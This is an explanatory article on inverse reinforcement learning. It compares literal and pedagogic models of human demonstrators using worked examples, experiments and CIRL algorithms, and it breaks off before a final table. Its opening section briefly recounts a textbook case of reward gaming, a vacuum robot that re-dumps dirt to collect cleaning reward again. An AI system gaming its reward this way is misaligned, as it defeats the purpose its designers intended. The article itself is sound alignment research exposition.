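# Literal and pedagogic models of human demonstrators in inverse reinforcement learning, and which is safer to assume

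## What is the difference between a person who pursues a goal and one who teaches it?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a set of methods for inferring a person's goal from her behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the goal by writing a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or actions, and an algorithm then looks for behaviour that earns a high score. An IRL algorithm instead starts from behaviour and looks for the reward function that would explain it. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) described algorithms for solving it.

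In the usual setting, a person knows the reward function and a robot (any artificial system that will later act on her behalf) does not. The robot observes and learns from a demonstration, which is one or more of the person's actions. To infer the reward function from the demonstration, the robot's designer has to assume something about why the person acts as she does. A "literal" person simply pursues the goal, while a "pedagogic" person chooses actions that reveal the goal to the robot. The same action can support different conclusions under the two assumptions, so the designer's choice matters even when the robot sees everything the person does.

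### Why infer a reward function at all?

Reward functions that people write by hand often reward the wrong thing. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) recall a textbook example of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt, which earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. Other tasks, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, have no obvious formula for success, as Rawat and Rust (2026) note in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A competent driver can demonstrate how to drive even though a designer may struggle to specify exactly how she should trade off the different things she cares about, a difficulty that Abbeel and Ng (2004) point out in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

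A robot that copies the driver instead of learning a reward function generalises badly. Ramachandran and Amir argue in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) that the reward function is usually the most succinct and transferable description of a task. When the environment changes, a robot that knows the reward can compute a new plan, whereas a record of steering movements at one junction is not much use at the next. The largest published real-world application that Rawat and Rust know of learns a reward function. Google Maps researchers fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Presumably almost all of those travellers were trying to reach a destination rather than teach the software anything.

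### From a model of the person to a belief about the reward

Behaviour rarely singles out one reward function. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well even with unlimited demonstrations, and real robots get only a few. Bayesian IRL therefore has the robot keep a probability for every candidate reward function and revise those probabilities as evidence comes in. For a demonstration d and a candidate reward r, Bayes' rule gives

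P(r | d) = P(d | r) · P(r) / Σ P(d | r′) · P(r′)

where the sum runs over all the candidates r′. The term P(r) is the prior, the robot's belief before it has seen anything. P(d | r) is the likelihood: how probable this demonstration would be if r were the person's goal. The left-hand side, the posterior, is what the robot believes afterwards.

The likelihood is the model of the person, and it contains everything the robot assumes about her motives. If a designer replaces one model with another, the posterior will generally change, even if the person's behavior is the same.

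By far the most common model treats her as Boltzmann-rational. She chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a | s, r) = exp(β · Q(s, a; r)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′; r))

Here s is the situation, a is the action she takes, and a′ runs over all the actions open to her. Q(s, a; r) is the total reward she can expect if she takes a now and acts optimally from then on. The number β sets how reliably she picks the better option. If she has two actions, one worth 1 and the other 0, she takes the better one about 73% of the time with β = 1 and over 99% of the time with β = 5. As β falls towards zero, her choices become random. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) note in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that as β grows without limit, she chooses only the best actions, picking evenly among any that tie. For a demonstration with several steps, the robot multiplies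 the probabilities of the individual actions.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) traces the formula to a choice rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. Rawat and Rust show that econometricians use the same expression, called multinomial logit, to infer consumers' preferences. Ramachandran and Amir interpret β as the robot's confidence in the person's ability to choose well. They explicitly assume that she is trying to maximise her total reward (so she is not experimenting) and that her way of acting stays fixed over time.

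The formula has no term for an observer, so a person who fitted it exactly would behave the same way whether or not a robot was watching.

### Doing a task and showing it

People may well behave differently when they know that someone is learning from them. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2016) uses the example of cooking a chicken. A cook making dinner works efficiently and avoids contaminating the other food. If she wants to teach a complete novice, she might wash her hands in full view after touching the raw meat, so that the novice has a chance to learn that raw meat must not touch anything else. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point with coffee. Brewing a cup quickly while a robot watches is an inefficient way to teach it. A person who wanted the robot to be able to make coffee would do better to show it where she keeps the spare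 supplies and what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hot plate too long.

A demonstration teaches well when it rules out other interpretations. In an example from Ho and colleagues, someone who draws three even numbers at random from a finite list, with replacement, is as likely to draw 2, 2, 2 as 2, 18, 202. But a learner who sees the first set will probably conclude that the concept is "the number 2", so a helpful teacher picks the second. To choose this way, the teacher needs a theory of how the learner draws conclusions. A learner who knows that a teacher chose the examples can infer more from them than one who takes them for random draws.

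### Four players

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, arrange these possibilities in a short ladder with two humans and two robots.

- H0, the literal human, acts with some noise to maximise the reward and ignores what the robot will learn. In the simplest version, the probability that she gives demonstration d is proportional to exp(r(d)), where r(d) is the reward the demonstration earns.
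- R0, the literal robot, applies Bayes' rule with H0's probabilities as the likelihood. This is standard Bayesian IRL.
- H1, the pedagogic human, chooses demonstrations that are informative to R0. The probability that she gives d when the true reward is r is proportional to the belief in r that R0 would hold after seeing d.
- R1, the pedagogic robot, applies Bayes' rule with H1's probabilities as the likelihood. Fisac and colleagues call such a robot "pragmatic", by analogy with a listener who considers why a speaker chose those words.

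(Twice in their text Milli and Dragan describe R1 as assuming that the human is literal. This is a slip for "pedagogic". The formula next to the description uses H1's probabilities in both places.)

H1 chooses demonstrations for a robot that takes her literally. She does not count on the robot noticing that she is teaching, although R1 does notice. Ho and colleagues make her behaviour adjustable by raising R0's belief to a power α before turning it into a probability. With α = 0 she picks demonstrations at random, and with α = 1 she follows the proportional rule above. As α grows, she comes closer to always giving the single most informative demonstration.

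Researchers differ over why H1 teaches. In Ho and colleagues' model, influencing the robot's belief is her goal in itself. In Fisac and colleagues' model, she wants the task to go well and teaches only to the extent that a better-informed robot will help her more. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also take this second approach, so she values an action both for the direct progress it makes and for the help it leads the robot to give.

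In game theory, a common-payoff game is one in which all players receive the same payoff. An assistance game is a common-payoff game in which the person knows the reward function and the robot must infer it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced it under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), partly to avoid a problem with naive IRL, where a robot that watched someone get coffee in the mornings and adopted her reward function as its own would start trying to get coffee for itself. In the assistance game, the robot's payoff is the human's actual reward, so it does well by getting the coffee for her. Because both players gain when the robot knows more, the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though the rules require neither.

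Learning from demonstrations is an assistance game in two phases. First the person demonstrates. Then the robot either acts, and both players receive the reward that it earns, or it names its best guess at the reward function, and both receive a payoff for accuracy. Milli and Dragan write the payoff of a human H paired with a robot R as U(H, R) and define the ladder by two operations:

R_k = BR(H_k)

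H_(k+1) = IR(R_k)

BR stands for best response, the robot strategy that earns the highest payoff against the given human. IR stands for improving response, a new human strategy that earns at least as much against R_k as H_k did. Milli and Dragan require only an improving response from the human because they consider it unrealistic to expect her to find the most informative demonstration every time. Their theorem that the literal robot is more robust to a wrong model of the human depends almost entirely on these two definitions.

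H2 could teach R1, R2 could reason about H2, and so on through what Fisac and colleagues describe as an infinite hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs. Most of the debate concerns the lowest four levels, which are called H0, R0, H1 and R1 here. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac number them in a single sequence, as H0, R1, H2 and R3, so R1 in their paper refers to the literal robot, which is R0 here.

### Grass or pavement

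In Milli and Dragan's example, a person walking to a destination can cross the grass or keep to the pavement. The robot must learn whether the grass is allowed. It has two candidate reward functions, "allowed" and "forbidden", each with a prior probability of 1/2, and both permit the pavement. If "allowed" is true, both routes are equally good.

Start with H0. Under "allowed" the two routes have the same value, so the Boltzmann formula gives each a probability of 1/2, whatever β is. Under "forbidden" the pavement is better, and if β is very large she always takes it. (A noisier H0 would sometimes stray. With β = 1 and a penalty of 2 for stepping on the grass, she would do so about 12% of the time.)

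Now R0 watches her take the pavement. The probability of that was 1 under "forbidden" and 1/2 under "allowed", so its belief in "forbidden" becomes

(1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3

Had she crossed the grass, R0 would have been certain of "allowed", since H0 never sets foot on forbidden grass.

H1 knows all this. Suppose "allowed" is true. R0 will assign "allowed" probability 1 if she crosses the grass and 1/3 if she takes the pavement. She chooses each path in proportion to these probabilities, so she crosses the grass with probability 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 3/4. If "forbidden" is true, crossing the grass would make R0 assign "forbidden" probability 0, so she always takes the pavement.

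R1 expects the person to act like H1. Such a person would be on the pavement with probability 1 under "forbidden" and 1/4 under "allowed", so when R1 sees the person there, its belief in "forbidden" becomes 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 4/5.

In Milli and Dragan's figure, the pedagogic human always crosses the grass when "allowed" is true, as she would in the limit of very large α. If she walks on the pavement, R1 becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, because that walk has probability zero under "allowed".

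| The human that the robot assumes | Chance that she crosses the grass if "allowed" is true | Robot's belief in "forbidden" after it sees her on the pavement |
|---|---|---|
| H0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| H1, α = 1 | 3/4 | 4/5 |
| H1, α = 2 | 9/10 | 10/11 |
| H1, always the most informative route | 1 | 1 |

Moving up a level has a similar effect to raising α, but the change is slower. If H2 chooses in proportion to R1's beliefs (the α = 1 version), she crosses permitted grass with probability 5/6, and R2 assigns probability 6/7 to "forbidden" after seeing her take the pavement. At the next level, these probabilities are 7/8 and 8/9. Both approach 1 as the levels increase, and in the limit the two players share a perfect code in which grass means "allowed" and pavement means "forbidden".

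### Too strong and too weak

All these beliefs follow correctly from Bayes' rule, provided the robot is right about the person. Trouble starts when it is wrong.

Suppose the person is H0 and the robot is R1, and she takes the pavement. R1 treats this as evidence that crossing the grass is not allowed, since a teacher would probably have crossed if she could. But H0 was not signalling. If crossing is allowed, she is equally likely to take the pavement or the grass, so her choice supports only a 2/3 probability that it is not allowed. R1 overestimates this probability as 4/5, or as certainty if it expects the decisive teacher shown in the figure.

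Being certain that the grass is forbidden is much worse than believing it with probability 4/5. A robot at 4/5 can recover, because its belief in "forbidden" drops to zero the first time the person crosses the grass. A certain robot has already given "allowed" a probability of zero, and under Bayes' rule no later evidence can raise it. If the person crosses the grass the next morning, both candidates have probability zero and the formula divides zero by zero. When the human is literal and the grass is permitted, R1 has an even chance of becoming wrongly certain after a single walk.

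The opposite pairing is H1 with R0. The person keeps to the pavement, and she would probably have crossed the grass if that were acceptable, so her choice supports a belief of 4/5 in "forbidden" (or certainty, if she is the decisive kind). R0 reaches only 2/3, so its inference is too weak. But if she repeats the walk and R0 counts each one as fresh evidence, its odds on "forbidden" double every time, and its belief reaches 32/33 after five walks. With α = 1, R1 quadruples the odds with each walk and passes that level after three.

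How much either error matters depends on what the robot does with its belief. If it only has to name the likelier reward function, which is how Milli and Dragan score it, the errors in this example don't affect its score, because both robots answer "forbidden" after a walk on the pavement and "allowed" after a walk on the grass. Both robots have an accuracy of 3/4 with H0 and, at α = 1, 7/8 with H1, so the improvement comes entirely from the human.

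Suppose the robot has seen the person stay on the pavement and must now act on its belief by making its own trip. A shortcut across the grass gains 1 if "allowed" is true and loses some amount c if "forbidden" is true. R0, with a belief of 1/3 in "allowed", takes the shortcut whenever c is below 1/2. R1, with a belief of 1/5, takes it only when c is below 1/4. When c is between 1/4 and 1/2, R0 crosses the grass and R1 goes round. R0's choice has the higher expected value if the person was H0, and R1's does if she was H1.

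## Do people teach when they know a learner is watching?

Whether a robot is more likely to meet H0 or H1 depends partly on how people behave. Ho and colleagues ran two online experiments on this for *Showing versus Doing*. They asked some people to do a task and others to show it to a partner, and compared the paths the two groups took. Milli and Dragan later used data from the second experiment to compare R0 with R1, so its design matters for that comparison too.

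### What the model of showing predicts

Ho and colleagues' model of showing is H1 applied to whole paths through a grid. For each candidate reward function, they compute how likely a Boltzmann-rational person would be to follow each path. (Their Boltzmann formula uses a temperature λ = 1/β, so a small λ means a reliable person.) A grid allows infinitely many paths, so they keep only those below a maximum length that have at least a minimum probability under some candidate. H1 then chooses among the remaining paths by the usual rule, based on what R0 would believe after seeing each one.

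A path's reward affects H1's choice only through what R0 would infer from the path. If wandering makes the goal clearer, the model predicts that H1 will wander.

It also predicts a preference between equally short routes. Suppose a person starts in the middle of the bottom row of a grid three squares wide and two high. The reward is in one of the top corners, and she knows it is the left one. She can go left and then up, or up and then left. But going up is also a sensible first move towards the right corner. Someone clumsy heading for the right corner could go up and then reach the left corner through a single mistake, whereas going left and then up would take two. R0 allows for mistakes, so it is more confident that the reward is on the left after seeing her go left first, and H1 therefore prefers that route. Ho and colleagues prove the general point for a small grid of this kind.

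Their first experiment tested the prediction on 60 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They excluded one worker because of missing data. The grid had three possible reward locations. The "Do" group knew where the reward was and earned a bonus for reaching it. The "Show" group also knew this, but their bonus depended on how well a randomly matched partner did after seeing their moves. For the two locations where the model predicts a difference, the Show group took the more revealing path an average of 1.82 times per location, compared with 1.05 times for the Do group.

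The model predicts no difference between the groups for the third location, but people in the Show group swerved more often on their way there (0.83 times on average, against 0.26), perhaps to signal that they were then heading straight for it. So people may teach in ways that the model of a teacher leaves out. This is a minor problem for a psychologist but could be a bigger one for R1, which has to explain every swerve with the model it has.

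### Safe and dangerous colours

The second experiment gave people something harder to teach. It also had 60 participants, with 29 in each condition after two were excluded for missing data. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of the procedure.

Each participant moved a circle up, down, left or right through a grid of coloured tiles. A yellow goal tile ended the round and was worth 10 points. (In training, this was split into 5 points for the tile and 5 for completing the round.) White tiles were worth nothing. Each of the other three colours, orange, purple and cyan, could be either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points per step), so there were eight possible reward functions.

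All participants began with training. In a learning round, they found out which colours were dangerous by losing points. They then applied what they had learned to a new grid, without feedback. They completed eight such pairs of rounds, one for each reward function, in random order. The future teachers had therefore faced the learner's problem eight times before the test, which is more preparation than most owners of a household robot will have.

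In the test, each participant played one round with each reward function. Both groups knew which colours were safe, and each point changed their bonus by 2 cents. Only the Show group read that another person would watch their moves without seeing the points and then apply the lesson to a different grid, and that this partner's points would also count towards the participant's bonus. Ho and colleagues actually paid the Show group as if every partner had done as well as possible. Nothing suggested to the participants that they were teaching a robot.

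The Do group mostly took efficient routes to the goal. The Show group crossed several safe colours where one would have been enough, stayed on safe coloured tiles when white ones were available, and stepped back and forth across the border between two safe colours.

| Average per round | Do | Show |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of coloured tiles among all tiles visited after the first coloured one | 0.82 | 0.87 |
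| Number of times a participant returned to a square | 0.10 | 1.38 |

Entropy measures how evenly a person spread her visits over the three colours, and it is zero if she stepped on only one. The differences in the first two rows are modest, but the difference in the last row is large. Returning to places they had already visited was rare among people who were just doing the task and common among people who were demonstrating it.

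Ho and colleagues also checked whether the Show group was just behaving more randomly. They fitted both models to both groups and let λ vary, so that the literal model could allow for any level of noise. The literal model still described the Do group better, and the pedagogic model described the Show group better. The best-fitting α for the Show group was 1 for five of the eight reward functions, and 5, 10 and 20 for the others. With α that low, a robot that assumes people always give the single most informative demonstration would overestimate how informative their demonstrations are.

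### Three changes at once

The experiment is good evidence that people can teach by demonstration and will do so when asked, but weaker evidence about what they do when they only know that a learner is watching. Unlike the Do group, the Show group had an audience, an instruction to show and a financial stake in the partner's success. Someone who makes coffee in front of a household robot has an audience, but perhaps no instruction or financial stake. The experiment did not test this situation, so she might behave like either group or somewhere in between.

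Teaching also required little sacrifice. Extra steps on white or safe tiles took time but didn't lose points, and the two groups did not differ detectably in the points they won. People in a hurry might teach much less.

In a later experiment in *Communication in Action*, people did have to give up points to teach. Ho and colleagues gave 80 people a grid in which they earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each step and 10 for each red tile. Green "jumper" tiles could carry a person over the next tile. The jumpers worked three times out of four in rounds where they were strong, and once in four where they were weak. The 41 people in the Show group knew that a partner would have to say whether the jumpers were strong or weak, and that the partner's answer would win or lose them 50 points.

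A person can tell her partner that the jumper is strong by jumping at a red tile. The expected loss from landing on red is 2.5 points with a strong jumper and 7.5 with a weak one, so taking the risk suggests that she thinks the jumper is strong, even if the jump fails. This works only if the partner considers what she was trying to do, because a partner who just counted successful jumps would learn as much from safe ones.

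The Show group made 0.71 more jumps per round than the Do group, and the odds that any given jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high. So people accept some cost to teach, at least when the partner's success is worth much more to them. But because the partner's answer was worth money, we can't tell from this result whether they valued the partner's understanding in itself or only for the money it would bring them.

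The Do group was not perfectly literal either. In the colour experiment, adding teaching to the model did not significantly improve its fit to the Do group's moves (p = 0.15). In the jumper experiment it did, but by much less than for the Show group. People may teach a little even without a pupil, or the extra parameters may have captured some other departure from efficient planning.

### Who learns more from a teacher?

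To test whether a robot learns more from showing, Ho and colleagues fed the paths from the colour experiment to an existing algorithm, maximum-likelihood IRL. The algorithm adjusts a weight for each tile type until the observed paths are as probable as possible, on the assumption that the person is simply pursuing reward. It is a literal learner like R0, except that it produces a single best estimate. Overall, the weights it recovered were closer to the true ones when it learned from the Show group than from the Do group.

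A Do participant who reaches the goal over white tiles gives the algorithm little evidence about purple tiles. A Show participant who goes out of her way to cross purple gives it good evidence that purple is harmless, even if the algorithm doesn't model her as teaching.

However, Ho and colleagues allowed the algorithm to give a positive weight only to the goal tile. Without this restriction, a literal learner that saw someone step back and forth between orange and purple might have concluded that she liked being on those tiles. The restriction was reasonable because no other tile was ever worth more than zero, but a robot in a kitchen would not usually have such information in advance.

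Human learners benefit as well. In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) showed new observers the 464 demonstrations from the colour experiment (58 people, eight rounds each). Each observer saw one demonstration and judged whether each colour was safe or dangerous. Half of the observers read that their partner knew they were watching and was trying to show them which colours were safe. The other half were not told this. Two observers judged each demonstration under each instruction, so the design called for 1,856 people.

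This arrangement, like the ladder of humans and robots, separates whether the demonstrator was teaching from whether the learner thought so. Demonstrations from the Show group multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.5, and telling the observer to expect a teacher multiplied them by 1.14. For an observer who would otherwise be right 75% of the time, the first effect would raise accuracy to about 82% and the second to about 77%. Each also raised observers' confidence by a little over 3 points on a 100-point scale.

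The benefit of expecting a teacher did not detectably depend on whether the demonstrator had actually been teaching. This is a little surprising, because an observer who reasons like R1 should gain most from real teachers and might do worse with people who were only doing the task. But the benefit was small and only just significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference between the two. People who hear that a partner is trying to show them something may also just watch more carefully.

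Ho and colleagues used the same design with the jumper tiles and recruited 320 observers. Demonstrations from the Show group more than doubled the odds of a correct answer. Telling observers that their partner was teaching made no significant difference (p = 0.90). Ho and colleagues suggest that this information could add little because observers had to choose between only two possibilities and the demonstrations were already clear.

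In both experiments, most or all of the gain came from the demonstrator. That is encouraging for R0, which can benefit from a teacher without recognising her. But expecting a teacher can still matter a lot. In an experiment by Butler and Markman, which Ho and colleagues discuss, an adult who was tidying up put a wooden block on some paperclips, and the paperclips stuck to it. The children then got similar blocks that were not magnetic. Four-year-olds who had heard "Look, watch this" beforehand explored these blocks more, and tried more often to pick up paperclips with them, than those who had seen the adult do the same thing without comment or apparently by accident. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern. Putting a block on paperclips is an odd way to tidy up, so a literal observer would treat it as noise, while an observer who expects a teacher has a reason to take it seriously.

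### Trading points for understanding

In the 2016 model, H1 cares only about what the observer believes. The Show group had to think about their own points too, so Ho and colleagues replaced the model in 2018 with one in which the person weighs the two against each other at every step:

value of a step = points earned + κ · (b′ − b)

Here b is the observer's belief in the true reward function before the step, b′ is that belief after it, and κ sets how much the person cares about teaching. If κ is zero, she is H0. Suppose κ is 10 and the observer starts with a belief of 1/8 in each of the eight reward functions. A detour that raises the belief in the true one to 1/2 is worth 10 × 3/8 = 3.75 points to her, so she will take it if it loses her 2 points. If κ is 5, the detour is worth only 1.875 points, so she won't take it.

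The modeled demonstrator also plans ahead, considering how each step will change what the observer thinks and what she could usefully do next. This is how the model can produce the long, repetitive paths that some participants took. When Ho and colleagues reanalyzed the 2016 data, adding teaching to the model significantly improved the fit for seven of the eight reward functions in the Show group and one of eight in the Do group.

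Ho and colleagues later fitted a version of this model to each participant separately. Including teaching in the model improved the fit much more in the Show group on average, but the improvement varied widely between people. Some evidently took the instruction to show more seriously than others, or were better at it. Using a single value of κ or α for everyone is therefore a simplification, and a robot that does so will misread some people.

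A demonstrator's behaviour gives some indication of whether they are teaching. Ho and colleagues simulated an observer that inferred both the colours and whether the demonstrator was trying to be informative. The probability it assigned to teaching was higher for the Show group, but only by about 9 percentage points on average.

### How good are people at it?

All these experiments compare people who are teaching with people who are not. Compared with the best possible teacher, people look less impressive.

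Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, worked out what the best demonstrations for an IRL algorithm would be. Their learner assumes that each choice a person makes is worth at least as much to her as any alternative, which gives an inequality that the reward function must satisfy. Suppose she walks over 18 squares of light terrain instead of 2 squares of dark terrain. The learner can then rule out every reward function in which the penalty for a dark square is less than nine times the penalty for a light one. If the light route had also been the shortest, her walk would have given the learner almost no information about the terrain.

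A good teacher therefore starts from a place where the decision is close. Cakmak and Lopes wrote an algorithm that finds such places by sampling many possible reward functions and choosing the demonstration that eliminates the most. In two navigation tasks with different types of terrain, one well-chosen demonstration was enough, and a learner that saw demonstrations from random starting points needed about 16 times as many to perform similarly. In two other navigation tasks, with a choice between two destinations, the learner with random starting points needed about 8 times as many demonstrations as the one taught by the algorithm.

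Cakmak and Lopes then asked Mechanical Turk workers to teach the same tasks. This time the learner was supposed to be a robot that participants had to prepare for a mission on a foreign planet. Participants only had to choose a starting square, and the software drew the best path from there, so they couldn't make mistakes along the way. Even with this help, people who received no advice taught suboptimally. Other participants, who were told the idea behind the algorithm, chose more informative demonstrations.

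This doesn't conflict with the findings of Ho and colleagues, because people can be much more informative than someone who isn't teaching and still fall well short of the optimum. It supports Milli and Dragan's decision to require only an improving response from H1, but it is a problem for a robot that assumes an expert teacher. In the grass example, a robot that assumes α = 2 when the person's α is 1 correctly models her as teaching, but still assigns too high a probability to the grass being forbidden when she keeps to the pavement.

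Part of the difficulty may be that even a willing teacher who knows exactly what she wants can have no action that expresses it. *Show or Tell?* (2020) describes a cooperative game in which people taught either by demonstration or in words. Demonstrations were more robust when the teacher and learner perceived the situation differently, but they were less likely to convey nuanced information.

### Can people be brought to behave as the robot assumes?

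If people don't match the robot's model of them, a designer can try to change how they teach. Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, use the term "teaching guidance" for instructions on how to choose informative examples for a particular learner. They expect people to need this guidance because human teaching is adapted to human learners, and an algorithm may need quite different examples.

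They tested the idea on classification, where the learner has to work out which objects belong to a category. If objects have six yes-or-no features and the category is "red and round", four examples are enough to teach it. The teacher shows a red, round object, then another red, round object that differs from the first in all four other features, which proves that those features are irrelevant. She then shows an object that differs from a known member only in not being red, and one that differs only in not being round. Few people would think of this sequence unprompted, but it is easy to follow once explained.

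For problems without such a recipe, Cakmak and Thomaz gave people a rule of thumb to show borderline cases. In four web-based experiments, they compared how people taught with each kind of guidance and how they taught when they knew only that they should teach efficiently. Without guidance, people often failed to produce the best sequence of examples. Guidance substantially improved their teaching in all three problem domains.

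These were not IRL tasks, but together with Cakmak and Lopes's result for navigation, they suggest that people can learn to teach a machine better. It is less clear that this favours R1, because guidance makes demonstrations more informative for a literal learner too, as long as it was written for one. R1's likelihoods also have to match how people choose after the training. If the designer sets α for trained teachers but an untrained person gives the demonstration, R1 will infer too much from it.

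A designer could instead ask people just to do the task. The Do group in the colour experiment behaved much as the literal model predicts. Ho and colleagues had only told them which colours were safe and paid them for their points. But nobody had told that group about an observer. A person who knows that a robot is learning from her might find that hard to ignore, even if the designer asks her to.

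## What does a robot gain by expecting to be taught?

The person in an assistance game has a reason to teach the robot, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this can change what she should do. Even when the robot expects her to choose the most rewarding action, a different action is sometimes a better demonstration.

### Paperclips and staples

In their example, a person needs office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. She first makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot sees her choice and makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Both players receive the total value of everything the two of them made.

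Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. R0 concludes that θ is somewhere below 1/2 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her output is worth only 1. A literal person would do that only if she valued the two equally, so R0 makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore reduces the value of her own output by 0.02 but raises the value of the robot's by 4.1.

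Making two staples gives a total of 92(1 − θ), and making one of each gives 51. One of each is therefore better for her whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. H0 would choose it only when θ is 1/2, so H0's behaviour is not the best response to R0.

The theorem shows only that such games exist, and the gain in this one is small. The range covers about 11% of the possible values of θ, and within it teaching gains her 2.5 on average, on a total of about 50. R1 would also do exactly what R0 does, so expecting to be taught gains the robot nothing in this game. When R1 sees one of each, it infers that θ is between 0.45 and 0.55 and makes 50 of each, and when it sees two staples, it makes 90 more.

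Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then compared simulated experts with simulated teachers on a navigation task. The person steered the robot around a grid for the first half of the game, and the robot then started from a random square and had to earn reward by itself. It used maximum-entropy IRL, a literal method that expects better paths to be exponentially more likely. The expert simply maximised her reward. The teacher chose the path with the highest value of

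reward of the path − η · ‖φ_θ − φ(path)‖²

Here φ(path) counts the features of the squares she visits, φ_θ is the count the robot would expect from someone with her reward function, and η sets how much she cares about matching it.

The expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. The teacher visited both areas of high reward. Over 500 random reward functions, the robot lost less reward and estimated the reward function more accurately after learning from the teacher than from the expert. The teacher did best when the robot expected a moderate amount of noise in her demonstration. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing from her, and one that expected perfection could not distinguish between reward functions that share the same best path.

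Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach. That is a reason to doubt R0's model of the person. But their experiment did not include R1, so all of the improvement came from the teacher.

### Soup or salad

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* gives an example where the improvement comes from the robot instead. A person wants to make soup, but her robot starts out believing that she wants salad, and she can't or won't tell it what she wants. Both recipes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Salad also needs chopped spinach, and soup needs the tomatoes puréed. Both the person and the robot can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée or toast.

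This leaves her with no step that signals soup, because everything useful she can do for soup is also part of making salad. She waits on the second turn.

She acts the same way with both robots, but they interpret her waiting differently. R0 assumes that she acts as if it already knew the recipe. Presumably such a person might leave the spinach to the robot, so R0 still believes she wants salad when she waits, and the meal fails. R1 assumes that she knows what it believes and will correct it if it is wrong. It concludes that she wants soup, because she would have added the spinach if she had wanted salad, and they finish the soup together.

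To compute this solution, Fisac and colleagues make the value of an action depend on the robot's belief b. They write it Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H and a_R are the two players' actions. The person sees the robot's move and then chooses with probability proportional to exp(β · Q). This is the Boltzmann formula again, but an action that corrects the robot now has a higher Q. The robot then updates its belief:

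b′(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) · b(θ)

The two rules depend on each other. How much the robot should infer from her waiting depends on how likely she is to wait under each recipe, which in turn depends on what the robot would infer. Fisac and colleagues look for a fixed point, a pair of rules that are each correct given the other. They work backwards from the last turn, when there is no later help to influence and so only the immediate reward matters. Under the resulting rules, each player fully anticipates the other, which puts them well beyond H1 and R1 on the ladder.

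They also computed the success rate with four recipes, for a literal human with a literal robot and for the fixed-point pair.

| How reliably the person chooses | Literal pair | Pedagogic pair |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly | 71% | 100% |

These are large gains, but the human and the robot change together, so the table doesn't show how much the robot contributes. The results also assume that the person can work out what the robot believes, and that both players have settled on the same fixed point, though there may be several. For example, a person with a red button and a blue button could press red to ask for the red object or, just as consistently, for the blue one. Fisac and colleagues note that people tend to converge on the obvious convention, but their equations don't single it out.

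### Solving larger games

Solutions of this kind initially took a great deal of computation. The standard method used an imaginary coordinator who chose a rule specifying in advance what the person would do for every possible goal. If the person has three actions and the goal is one of six recipes, there are 3⁶ = 729 such rules, and the coordinator has to consider each one with every possible robot action.

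Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to skip most of this work. A Bellman update computes the value of a plan from the values of its possible continuations. Because the person knows the goal, an algorithm that has fixed the robot's plan can work out her best reply directly:

V_σ(s, θ) = r(s, θ) + γ · max over a_H of Σ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) · V_σ(a_H)(s′, θ)

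σ is the robot's plan, which starts with the action a_R, and σ(a_H) is the rest of the plan after the person takes action a_H. T gives the probability of each next situation s′, and γ discounts later rewards. The algorithm now searches only over the robot's plans, and Malik and colleagues prove that it still finds the optimal solution. To allow for a person who makes mistakes, they can also replace the maximum with an average over her actions, weighted by how likely she is to take each one.

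With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. With four or more recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved a problem with six recipes in 0.31 seconds.

The solutions to these larger games also involve teaching. In one game, a sandwich needs one portion of meat and two of bread, and soup needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. A literal person might start with any of the three ingredients if she wants soup, and with meat or bread if she wants a sandwich. If R0 sees her start with bread, it assigns the sandwich a probability of only 3/5. In the pedagogic solution, she starts with tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing wastes a turn, but it avoids confusing the robot. The pedagogic pair made the right meal every time, while the literal pair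 failed up to half the time.

### How much of the gain is the robot's?

Malik and colleagues also paired each robot with people it was not designed for. The table below gives the success rates with three ingredients and four recipes. The columns show the person that the robot expects, and "noisy" means Boltzmann-rational.

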